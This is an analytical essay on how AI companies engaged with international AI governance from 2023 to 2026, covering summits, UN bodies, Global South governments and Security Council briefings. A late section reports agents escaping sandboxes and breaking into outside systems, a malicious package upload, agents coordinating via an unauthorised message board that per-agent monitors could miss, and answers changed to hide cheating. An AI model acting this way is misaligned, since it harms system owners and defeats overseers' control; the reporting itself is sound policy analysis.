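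Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) described the mood as closer to that of a start-up conference than to the earlier summits. Before the event, OpenAI (2025) said it particularly looked forward to discussing how AI could drive economic growth. The programme also included labour leaders, whom the British organisers had left out at Bletchley. Christy Hoffman, head of the international union federation UNI Global Union, warned that a transition that included workers was possible but far from guaranteed.

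JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the audience that he was "not here to talk about AI safety", according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from a British defence think tank. Vance said that excessive regulation could kill the industry and asked for international regimes that would foster AI instead of strangling it. This was fairly close to LeCun's request in December. Vance also warned countries against cheap technology from authoritarian states, DW reported. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, also wanted less red tape, but he argued in his closing speech, after Vance had left, that people would not trust AI without some regulation.

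Sam Altman praised Vance's speech. Fox News reported that he especially liked the phrase "lightning in a bottle" and compared the moment to the Industrial Revolution or the start of the internet. In May 2023, Altman and two colleagues had written that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. His praise for a speech against heavy regulation gave governments a very different idea of what OpenAI wanted from them, though it did not formally contradict that proposal.

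Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity". In a statement published by Anthropic, he predicted that AI systems would resemble "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. He thought the summit had paid too little attention to keeping democracies ahead in AI, to security risks and to the effects on jobs. He cited Anthropic research that had found models could deceive their users if developers did not train them very carefully.

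Amodei asked governments to enforce the transparency of companies' safety plans and to help measure the most serious risks, partly through outside evaluators. This was weaker than the compulsory testing he had called for in San Francisco a few months before, because transparency rules can make a company publish its plan but not adopt a better one. He also wanted governments to pay more attention to the supply of advanced chips so that authoritarian countries would not gain military dominance. Limits on chip sales to China may be good security policy, but they would also slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

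Other critics were disappointed for different reasons. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *The Paris AI Summit*, also called the summit a missed opportunity but welcomed the move away from talk of existential threats. David Leslie, an AI ethics researcher, told Euronews (2025) that the summit should have done more about inequality, including fairer terms of trade between large technology companies and smaller countries. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group worried about extreme risks, urged countries not to sign the declaration because it found the text too vague, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*.

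### Two refusals in Paris

According to the Law Gazette, sixty national governments, including China's, signed the Paris declaration. The United States and Britain refused, apparently for opposite reasons. Britain objected that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Five months later, a minister, Baroness Twycross, repeated this explanation in a letter to the House of Lords and noted that Britain had signed the summit's agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity (Twycross, 2025).

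Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, told the BBC in *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that he found it difficult to identify what in the declaration the government disagreed with. But the government's stated reason fits Britain's earlier interest in testing for extreme risks, and it overlaps with Amodei's complaint.

The Americans gave no official reason for refusing. Many observers suspected that the administration disliked the declaration's language on diversity and inclusion, according to RUSI. The administration had not yet rejected all international rules, since Vance had asked for rules that would help the industry.

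### Bengio, Choi and Kratsios at the Security Council

The American position was much clearer on 24 September 2025, when South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, chaired a Security Council debate on AI. Both outside briefers were academics: Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal who chaired the scientific report on AI risks that governments had agreed to support at Bletchley, and Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford.

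According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), Bengio told the Security Council that AI might surpass most people at most mental tasks in five to ten years if trends continued, and that scientists still did not know how to design systems that would reliably follow instructions and not harm people. Nine months earlier, LeCun had assured the Council that superintelligent systems would remain under control. Bengio asked members to prepare for the possibility that they would not, even if that was unlikely.

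Bengio also warned governments not to "cede our collective human and national sovereignty to companies" or their models. He wanted international red lines and better technology for verifying agreements, because countries that distrust one another will not accept promises they cannot check. He had some interest of his own, having founded LawZero, a non-profit to develop safer AI. He told members about it and said the world needed many more such projects.

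Like LeCun, Choi was concerned that a few companies in a few countries built the most advanced models and that these models served many languages badly. But she looked to governments for a solution rather than relying on companies to give their models away. She asked governments to pay for research into smaller systems that need less data and computing power, and for shared computers that universities and poorer countries could use. She said public bodies had to fund the riskier experiments because markets favour quick profits.

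Several ministers were more critical of companies than most members had been in 2023. Panama's foreign minister, Javier Martínez-Acha Vásquez, said that private development of AI could not "continue to escape public scrutiny" and called for independent audits. Timothy Musa Kabba of Sierra Leone wanted a global framework to limit the harm that a few powerful countries and private companies could do. China and Russia both supported a central role for the UN, though Russia still thought the Security Council was the wrong forum. Russia also complained that the summits in Bletchley, Seoul and Paris had excluded most developing countries.

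Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told members that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" and global governance of AI. He described concern about "so-called existential risk" as one of several ideological fixations that hindered progress. Under Biden, Blinken had asked the Council to help enforce international norms. Kratsios instead offered American technology. He said the administration would help companies export it in complete packages so that allies and trading partners could build their own AI systems.

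The General Assembly had created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue the month before. Kratsios did not mention either body in his speech, and neither can regulate a company, so American developers could still contribute evidence to the panel or attend the dialogue without accepting the central control he opposed.

Companies that wanted binding international rules were in a harder position because most of the leading ones were American. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so one without the United States would not oblige Washington to regulate OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. The United States could also veto any Security Council resolution on the subject. That left national and state laws, European rules for companies that sold in Europe, and voluntary arrangements such as the OECD reports. Kratsios repeated the American rejection of global AI governance at the New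 Delhi summit in February 2026, according to the Daily Tribune's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026).

NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reported that many corporate leaders still supported urgent international cooperation on AI during that week at the UN. Binding global rules had become less likely, so a company could call for them without much fear of having to follow them. But an American company that did so now contradicted a government that bought its products, regulated it and was offering to promote its exports.

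## Governments outside the leading AI states, 2023 to July 2026

Many governments in the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific) objected that companies had seats at meetings where most states had none. More industry organisations than countries attended the Bletchley summit, and the attendees included Inflection AI but not Bangladesh, Egypt, Pakistan or South Africa. Most governments had still had no part in designing any global governance of AI when Kratsios rejected it in September 2025.

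### Which governments took part

The table sorts the participants by the UN's regional groups. The Western group includes western Europe, Australia, Canada, Israel, New Zealand, Türkiye and the United States. The last column shows how many countries had joined none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, according to the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024).

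| Regional group | UN members | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | G7 | OECD, 2024 | In none of the seven initiatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 44 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 25 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 13 | 13 | 6 | 24 | 0 |
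| **Total** | **193** | **28** | **27** | **7** | **38** | **118** |

Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries at Bletchley, and all three joined the ministers' statement in Seoul. Brazil and Chile attended Bletchley from Latin America. The two regions had five governments at Bletchley, compared with 20 companies headquartered in the United States.

The difference was greater in the smaller meetings. The same ten governments joined nine AI developers in the Bletchley statement on testing and agreed to the leaders' declaration in Seoul, and none of them was African or Latin American.

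As a government, Kenya could accept or refuse the Bletchley Declaration, a formal power that Meta lacked. But Meta took part in the session on testing and Kenya did not, and that session was a better place than the plenary to influence how states would examine new models.

### The Advisory Body and its company members

The seven initiatives in the Advisory Body's count were the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 ministers' statement, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement. Seven countries were party to all of them, which was the maximum possible because the G7 statement was open only to the G7's seven members.

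The finding that 118 countries were party to none of the seven arrangements is more robust, since joining any one would have taken a country off the list. It does not show that all 118 were shut out, because countries outside the OECD can adopt its AI principles and some may not have been interested. The count covers only arrangements set up by rich countries and large economies, and nine in ten African countries had joined none of them. It leaves out the UN's own texts, including two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024.

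Guterres announced the Advisory Body's members on 26 October 2023, a week before Bletchley. The UN's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists five who worked for technology companies: James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google's parent company, Alphabet; Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer; Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer; Hiroaki Kitano of Sony; and Nazneen Rajani of Hugging Face. Manyika co-chaired the group with Carme Artigas, who was Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation when Guterres appointed her.

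All the members served in a personal capacity, so Manyika did not speak for Google, and Google had not agreed to anything in the report he helped produce. The members still had employers whose business the recommendations would affect.

According to the UN, the 39 members came from 33 countries and were chosen from more than 2,000 nominations. The official list gives Manyika's country as Zimbabwe, Murati's as Albania and Rajani's as India, so three employees of US-based companies added to the group's geographical range. They may well have brought a different perspective from their American colleagues, but not the perspective of the Zimbabwean or Indian government.

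The company members do not seem to have softened the Advisory Body's criticism of the industry. The body called the concentration of decision-making in the AI sector unjustifiable and warned that leaving governance "in the hands of a few developers", or the countries that host them, would be deeply unfair to everyone else. IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity* quotes a UN press release with a similar criticism of "a few multinational companies in a few countries".

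The Advisory Body recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange on technical standards, a fund and a training network for poorer countries, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. It wanted technology companies to contribute expertise to the dialogue and the standards exchange. It did not recommend an international agency with powers to monitor and enforce, though it thought one might become necessary if the risks grew more serious. Many governments would also have opposed a strong agency, so the decision not to recommend one is poor evidence of company influence. The text also represented a majority view, and no member had to endorse every point.

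### A say in the rules and a share of the computers

Leaders from the Global South made their case most directly at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, where 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Four years earlier, only five delegations had mentioned it.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said AI "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape", because it would affect every state. Ronald Lamola, South Africa's foreign minister, also wanted Africa to help make the rules, and he cited the continent's supply of critical minerals as a bargaining point. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects these and other statements from that week.

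A practical objection to Mottley's principle is that governments with no frontier developer on their territory cannot inspect one, and that 193 governments take longer to agree than ten. But those governments can regulate how people use foreign models within their borders, and common rules work badly if most countries ignore them. The Advisory Body similarly argued in 2024 that narrow arrangements could not prevent a race to the bottom on safety and rights.

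Access to computers and skills came up even more often. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access so that the digital divide would not become an AI divide. Judith Suminwa Tuluka, prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, gave almost the same warning and backed a proposed fund for building capacity. She also linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals, including cobalt. According to figures from the UN's Scientific Panel cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10% or so.

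In the Advisory Body's May 2024 survey of 348 experts, respondents from outside the Western group were more concerned than Western respondents both about AI acting autonomously in unintended ways (3.28 against 2.95 out of 5) and about companies using AI in ways that harm customers (3.83 against 3.54). These results do not fit a simple division in which the North worries about future catastrophes and the South about present harms. Some Southern delegates did contrast the harms AI already does with the catastrophes that worry frontier developers, as Western campaigners often have, and Sierra Leone told the Security Council in 2024 about disinformation in fragile societies.

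The survey's organisers found its respondents through their own networks and referrals, so the results do not represent public opinion or official policy anywhere. Both groups rated autonomous AI well below several other dangers. The non-Western respondents were most concerned about states using AI in armed conflict and about inequality arising from who owns and controls the technology.

Another fear was that safety rules would protect the leading companies. A rule that slowed all frontier development equally would leave OpenAI and Google with their current models, data centres and customers, and would keep newcomers from catching up. Pakistan made this argument at the Security Council in September 2026, when it took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned against "a new form of gatekeeping". Rules that covered only the largest models would not apply directly to most Southern developers,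 but could still hurt them because many build on models that larger foreign companies give away.

### Control or investment

Southern governments wanted different things from the companies. Ecuador asked the UN Security Council for a binding framework in 2023, and Panama asked it for independent audits of private AI in 2025. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a UN convention on AI in September 2026.

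Argentina's president, Javier Milei, told the General Assembly that government control of AI gives some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". He promised not to regulate in advance, and offered tax incentives and limited liability for companies that operate with AI agents. Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, said "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia", though he acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war. Nigeria had joined the Bletchley Declaration in 2023.

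India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said each nation has a right to shape its own AI ecosystem and develop its own models. Exercising that right could mean imposing strict rules on foreign companies, offering them generous terms, or doing each at different times. A government that hopes to attract a data centre has a reason to be polite to the company that might build it, and governments in the Global South with little computing power of their own probably feel this pressure more than France or Japan does.

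### The companies in New Delhi

India hosted the next AI summit after Paris, the first in the Global South, from 16 to 20 February 2026. It drew hundreds of thousands of people and representatives of more than 100 countries, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*. The leaders of Brazil, Bolivia, Mauritius and Sri Lanka came, as did Guterres. Few Chinese participants attended, because the dates overlapped with the Chinese New Year.

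The Indian government treated the visiting chief executives as honoured guests. Prime Minister Narendra Modi posed on stage with Altman, Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang. Jett and Perlo (2026), in *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, noted that Altman and Amodei declined to hold hands in the photograph, and summarised India's pitch as a future for AI that the United States and China would not decide alone.

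On 19 February, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister for information technology, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, the companies' pledge. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture India's AI Trajectory From Consensus to Capability* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the participants. All seven had signed the Seoul commitments. Four Indian developers also joined the New Delhi pledge: BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket.

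Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* reported that the companies promised to improve understanding of how people actually use AI, in support of government policy on jobs and other matters, and to strengthen tests of how well models work in different languages and cultural settings. Vaishnaw called the testing especially important for the Global South, according to Asianet Newsable's *New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments unveiled at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In his speech, he presented India's whole AI strategy as a matter of democratisation, scale and sovereignty, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026).

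These promises met real needs. AI companies can see which tasks their customers give to a model, which a labour ministry usually cannot. Testing in more languages also has some safety value, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in Tamil. The companies would have had reason to do much of this anyway, since a model that works well in Hindi has several hundred million more potential users. The promise on languages is therefore more likely to last than the promise to stop dangerous projects, which costs money to keep. That same month, Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause.

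The new commitments were voluntary, like those in Seoul. Vaishnaw described them as being about measuring AI's use and performance. On that description, they would not have given governments in the Global South cheaper computing power or a say in whether a company should release a model.

Money mattered to the hosts at least as much as the pledge. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) credited the event in its headline with a $200 billion boost. The Indian conglomerate Adani was among those making billion-dollar infrastructure commitments, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Big Tech Writes Big Cheques at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) concluded that India wants to develop intelligence rather than "lease" it.

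On the sidelines of the summit, India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of chips and other technology. Fortune quoted an American official as saying that complete self-containment in technology was unrealistic for any country, but that strategic autonomy was possible and "America wants to help". The United States was offering India independence through closer ties with American suppliers. India may benefit from that, but this kind of independence differs from having Indian developers own the models and chips.

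More than 85 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed the summit's non-binding declaration. In Paris a year earlier, 60 countries had signed that summit's declaration and the United States had refused. The summits had become far more inclusive, while the companies' promises had shifted from dangerous models towards usage data and languages. Broader attendance was probably not the only cause of that shift, since American policy had also changed.

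### The Scientific Panel

On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies that the Advisory Body had proposed, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, by consensus in resolution 79/325. Guterres later recommended 40 experts for the panel, as IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* reported. They come from all five UN regions and have a three-year mandate. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, co-chair the panel.

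The panel's members come from academia, companies, civil society and the technical community, according to eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade. They serve in a personal capacity, as the Advisory Body's members did. The resolution requires them to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. It also allows no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation, which prevents one company from filling the panel, though several companies could each have someone on it. The Security Council has no such rules for its briefers.

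The panel presented its preliminary report in Geneva on 6 July 2026. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. This protects the panel from governments that would dislike its advice, and probably also from suspicion that members with company ties are shaping the rules. However, a minister from a small country who learns from the report that AI is concentrated in a few hands will find no advice in it on how to respond.

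Bengio was less reserved in public, saying that "concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests" were largely dictating the speed and direction of AI. According to the UN's automatic transcript, *Setting the Scene*, the members presenting the findings said that the risks fall disproportionately on the Global South because it relies heavily on foreign software and has less capacity to limit the damage. They also said that current AI serves only a handful of the world's more than 7,000 languages, but that at least 1,000 more have the foundations for it. One presenter called open-source AI an opportunity for developing countries, though not a solution to everything. LeCun had made a stronger version of that argument to the Security Council on Meta's behalf.

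Several presenters admitted that their evidence came mostly from rich countries. Studies of AI's effect on jobs, for example, focus on large firms, formal employment and English-speaking places. A panel with members from every region can therefore still have much less evidence about poorer countries than about rich ones.

Some of the panel's critics had worked for the UN on AI. Two days after the presentation, Virginia Dignum, a former member of the Advisory Body, and four colleagues published "The UN scientific panel on AI's preliminary report does not establish its independence" in Tech Policy Press (title as given in Tanner and colleagues' reading list).

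### Companies at the Geneva Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva the same day. The UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* counts delegations from 163 countries, nearly six times as many as at Bletchley. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants and more than 1,000 organisations from industry, civil society and elsewhere, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) gives more than 4,200 participants. Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador and one of the two co-chairs, said that many member states had been "eager to finally have a say", according to the UN's *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

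In Geneva, companies had to register and obtain accreditation, as campaign groups and universities did, and Google had no more right to speak than a charity. At Bletchley, the hosts had chosen which companies met which ministers. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the Geneva programme, which had separate plenary segments for governments and for mixed groups of participants. In the government segments, each country had three minutes, or five if a head of state or government spoke, and the microphone switched off automatically when the time ran out.

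The industry had also taken part in the six months of consultations beforehand. On a call in March 2026, a representative of CCIA (2026), an association of computer, internet and telecommunications companies, welcomed the Dialogue as a way "to advance shared understanding". AFICTA, an alliance of African technology businesses, published a joint business statement calling for better access to data and computing power and for governments to work with companies on rules for AI data. African governments were asking for many of the same things.

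There were more than 1,500 written submissions. Civil society, rather than companies, sent the largest share, and over half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A company that presented itself in Geneva chiefly as a source of training and technology would therefore have been offering governments their stated first priority.

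The UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* describes an exchange on the second afternoon, when a moderator asked a panellist who works with AI companies what makes governance credible to innovators. The panellist wanted rules to be "technology informed", because a rule could be out of date by the time governments finished it. The panellist also thought countries should standardise how they evaluate AI but adapt the rules for using it to each industry, and reward firms that build responsible systems. Governments could turn the evaluation proposal into a demand on frontier developers more easily than the others. Guterres had called the day before for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them.

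EJIL: Talk! found very little in the government statements about a forum for preventing AI from endangering peace and security. The statement by the Group of 77 and China, the UN's main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, while those by the European Union, Australia and Uruguay did. Access to technology was the only recurring theme that seemed capable of producing commitments.

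The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September 2026. They noted four areas of emerging agreement, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces: AI's promise for development, the need to close gaps in computing power and skills, the protection of human rights and especially of children, and the need for cooperation. Only the fourth explicitly mentions companies, in the statement that "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone".

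Nearly everyone could accept that sentence. A government that wants to restrain the companies can read it as denying them the right to govern themselves, while a company can read it as a reason to stay in the discussion. The four points assign no duty to developers. Two years earlier, the Advisory Body, co-chaired by a Google executive, had been blunter about the power of companies, perhaps because its 39 members did not have to satisfy 163 delegations. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes this as the main difficulty for any universal process, since including everyone gives it legitimacy but makes agreement on substance harder.

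According to the Global Network Initiative, participants at a side event complained that UN discussions of AI had created places to talk but had not shown how outsiders' contributions changed the results. Small campaign groups had the most to lose from this, because large companies can also lobby ministers at home.

The largest companies gained a more permanent place in Geneva the same week. On 2 July, Rwandan president Paul Kagame, Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff and the head of the International Telecommunication Union launched the AI for Good Global Commission, whose roughly 44 members include heads of state and company executives. The governments include Namibia, Nigeria, Rwanda and Togo, and the executives include Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Brad Smith of Microsoft, Manyika of Google and Clark of Anthropic. The commission's priority is the 2.2 billion people who are offline.

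Some governments in the Global South also joined groups led by the United States or China. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined the US-led Pax Silica in June, two weeks before El Salvador's ambassador co-chaired the Global Dialogue. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

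## Chief executives before the G7 and the Security Council, June to September 2026

In June 2026, the heads of several AI companies joined the G7 leaders for a working lunch in Evian, France, a few weeks before 163 countries sent delegations to Geneva. In September, three chief executives briefed the Security Council. Between the lunch and the briefing, several companies admitted that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers.

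### The lunch in Evian

Sam Altman asked for an international forum on guardrails for AI. He was asking for less than in May 2023, when he and two colleagues wrote that superintelligence would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. A forum has no inspectors and is only a place for governments to compare rules and test results. But the request went further than his praise for JD Vance's speech in Paris had suggested he would go. It was also compatible with American policy, because Kratsios had rejected "centralized control" by international bodies and a forum need not control anything.

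An American order had barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, so the company was dealing with the G7 governments in three roles at once. As an adviser, it could explain what the models did and what might go wrong. As a supplier, it wanted customers in the other six countries. It was also subject to an export control that only the US government could lift.

These roles conflict. A prime minister who hears that a new model is dangerous will want national experts to examine it, but an order of this kind obstructs them. At Bletchley, governments planned to share test results with countries where a model would be used, but they did not consider what to do if the developer's own government kept the model within its borders.

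The order also affected Anthropic as a supplier. A foreign bank or ministry that builds its work around an American model has to consider that the US government may block its access to the next version, even if the company wants to sell it. This strengthens the case for national models or models that anyone can download and keep. In September 2025 Kratsios had offered allies complete packages of American AI, but the order showed that these might not include the best models.

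There can be good security reasons for such a control, since a model that is very good at finding software flaws also helps attackers. Amodei himself had raised a similar concern about advanced chips and authoritarian countries at the time of the Paris summit. But an order against foreign nationals in general also covers citizens of allied countries.

### A summer of break-ins

Developers usually test their agents' hacking skills in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep an agent away from real systems. In 2026 this containment failed several times.

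OpenAI later confirmed that its agents were involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a public library of software packages. In July, its agents escaped their sandboxes during an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hugging Face reconstructed the attack and counted about 17,600 actions over five days, roughly one every 25 seconds.

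The UN's Scientific Panel published an account of the July attack as the General Assembly opened in September. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the account described a swarm of agents that had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Coordination makes supervision harder, because a monitor that checks one agent at a time may detect nothing alarming in any agent's share of the work.

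Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

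Anthropic blamed both the faulty connection and the models' behaviour, which it judged misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, which did not include a separate incident that British government testers had reported.

Google and Meta also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) and CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Neither briefed the Security Council in September. On the day of the briefing, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

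### Four speakers and two missing companies

France called the Council meeting for 23 September, during the General Assembly's busiest week. A few days earlier, the UN Secretary-General had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and growing inequality.

The meeting was the Council's first specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that the subject fell within the Council's responsibilities because AI was making knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Britain's case in 2023 had been broader, with the background paper ranging from peacekeeping to innovation, and Russia had doubted AI's connection with security.

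Bengio spoke first, as co-chair of the Scientific Panel, and Altman followed him in the chamber. Amodei and Delangue then spoke by video link. Altman and Amodei led companies whose models had broken into other people's systems that summer, and Delangue led one of the victims. No earlier company representative had briefed the Council so soon after an accident with their own product.

All three companies were American, although Hugging Face has French founders. The day before the meeting, The News International's *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks* (2026) reported that the Council had invited both DeepSeek and Moonshot, a Chinese developer backed by Alibaba.

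The two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, almost certainly did not brief the Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes only the four briefings, and a Chinese state news agency would be very unlikely to leave out a briefing by a Chinese company. It is unclear whether the companies declined, France changed its plans, or the first reports were wrong.

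Their absence affected the substance of the meeting as well as its balance. DeepSeek's models are free to download, so the company could have told members how a developer deals with a dangerous ability it discovers after release. Altman's and Amodei's companies mostly sell access to models that they keep on their own servers and can withdraw.

### Bengio's case for licences

Bengio, the bluntest of the four, told ambassadors that leading companies' agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide cheating. "They took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human," he said. He knew many people suspected the companies' warnings were a marketing stunt, but answered that independent experts had validated the evidence of the agents' actions.

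His list combined behaviour from different cases. For instance, the coordination through a message board involved OpenAI's agents, and Anthropic had found no concealment in its four incidents. Reading the list as a description of every leading model would make some of them look worse than the evidence supported.

The comparison with crime also needs care, because courts usually consider what a defendant knew or intended. A human security tester whose employer said the target was a simulation might have a defence. That defence would be much weaker if the tester had noticed signs that the target was real and carried on, which is close to what Anthropic said its models had done.

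Bengio described three threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He said no member of the Council could contain the danger alone. He asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote technical methods that make AI safe by design. He also called for licensing of frontier AI.

Under a licensing system, a company needs a regulator's permission to do something, and the regulator can refuse. Drug companies, for example, have to show that a medicine is safe and effective before they sell it. Licensing would therefore provide the power to stop a release, which Clark's 2023 proposals on testing lacked. The Security Council has no staff who could examine a model, so national regulators, and above all the American government, would probably have to issue the licences.

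In July, the Scientific Panel's co-chairs had declined to recommend policies, so Bengio was presumably giving his own view on licences, though he was briefing the Council as co-chair. His request for agreements on AI that is safe by design was close to the work of LawZero, the non-profit he founded.

### Whether the companies can slow down

Bengio then rejected the companies' frequent argument that competition traps them in a race. "The race is not a law of nature," he said, attributing it to choices, including the companies' own. He said the companies had claimed they would slow down if they could, and argued that they can.

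This is true of each company individually. No law obliges OpenAI to train a larger model next year, and its board could decide to wait. The companies reply that a laboratory that waits alone loses ground to its rivals and prevents very little. Each company can therefore make a defensible choice while the industry as a whole moves faster than any of them would like.

Competition law could prevent the companies from agreeing among themselves to go more slowly, because it generally forbids rivals to agree on holding back their products. A private agreement would also be hard to check and would not cover any company that refused to join.

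Bengio's two proposals complement each other. A regulator that held every applicant to the same conditions would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of caution, because a careful company's rivals would also have to wait. This would work fairly well among American companies, but it would not affect a Chinese developer unless China adopted similar conditions, which is one reason Bengio took the matter to an international body. Licensing could also protect the largest companies from smaller competitors that cannot afford to apply, the objection sceptics raised about regulation in 2023.

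ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) reported that Altman and Amodei had both called for slower AI development before the meeting. Amodei had published his call on 12 September, eleven days earlier, and he repeated it to the Council. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause by itself. The two positions are compatible if he thinks companies should slow down together but none should have to do so alone. However, a call for everyone to slow down requires nothing of Anthropic until somebody else responds, whereas the old promise could have required it to forgo a model.

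### Altman on standards and democracy

Altman said that advanced AI had to remain under meaningful human control. He said companies should not build systems unless they could provide strong evidence that they could align them, monitor them and keep them safe.

Altman's principle is stricter in one respect than the Seoul commitments, which OpenAI had signed. Under those commitments, a company stops if it cannot keep a model's risks below thresholds the company sets, but it can continue if nobody knows how large the risks are. Altman's principle puts the burden of proof on the developer, so uncertainty about the risks is a reason not to build the model.

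The principle is also difficult to apply. A company cannot test a model that does not yet exist, so the evidence would have to come from smaller models or from confidence in its methods. Clark and Amodei had both told governments in 2023 that new abilities appear unexpectedly, which makes smaller models an unreliable guide. Altman is not reported to have said who would judge whether the evidence was strong enough. If OpenAI judges its own evidence, the principle adds little to what the company already does. The July escape would be an obvious case to examine, since it happened during an evaluation that OpenAI was running.

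He set out three broader principles for AI: people should stay at the centre of decisions about it, the benefits of scientific progress and growth should be "by people and for people", and AI should help individuals realise their potential. These principles are uncontroversial among governments but too general to guide regulators.

His requests to states were more practical. He asked for common international standards for measuring frontier models' capabilities and assessing their risks, and for accurate, rapid systems for reporting and classifying incidents. He also asked for secure channels through which governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, could share information about weaknesses and threats.

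If a model finds a flaw in software that hospitals use, the hospitals need to know before criminals do. A public announcement would tell both at once, but a warning sent through the secure channels could reach the hospitals first. The channels would also be useful to OpenAI, which could warn those at risk without publishing details of how its model found the flaw.

According to Reuters, Altman said that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that democratic processes and accountable governments must shape them. He added that countries that compete and do not always like each other had come together before over a powerful new technology. His point about labs was similar to what Clark had told the Council about private companies three years earlier.

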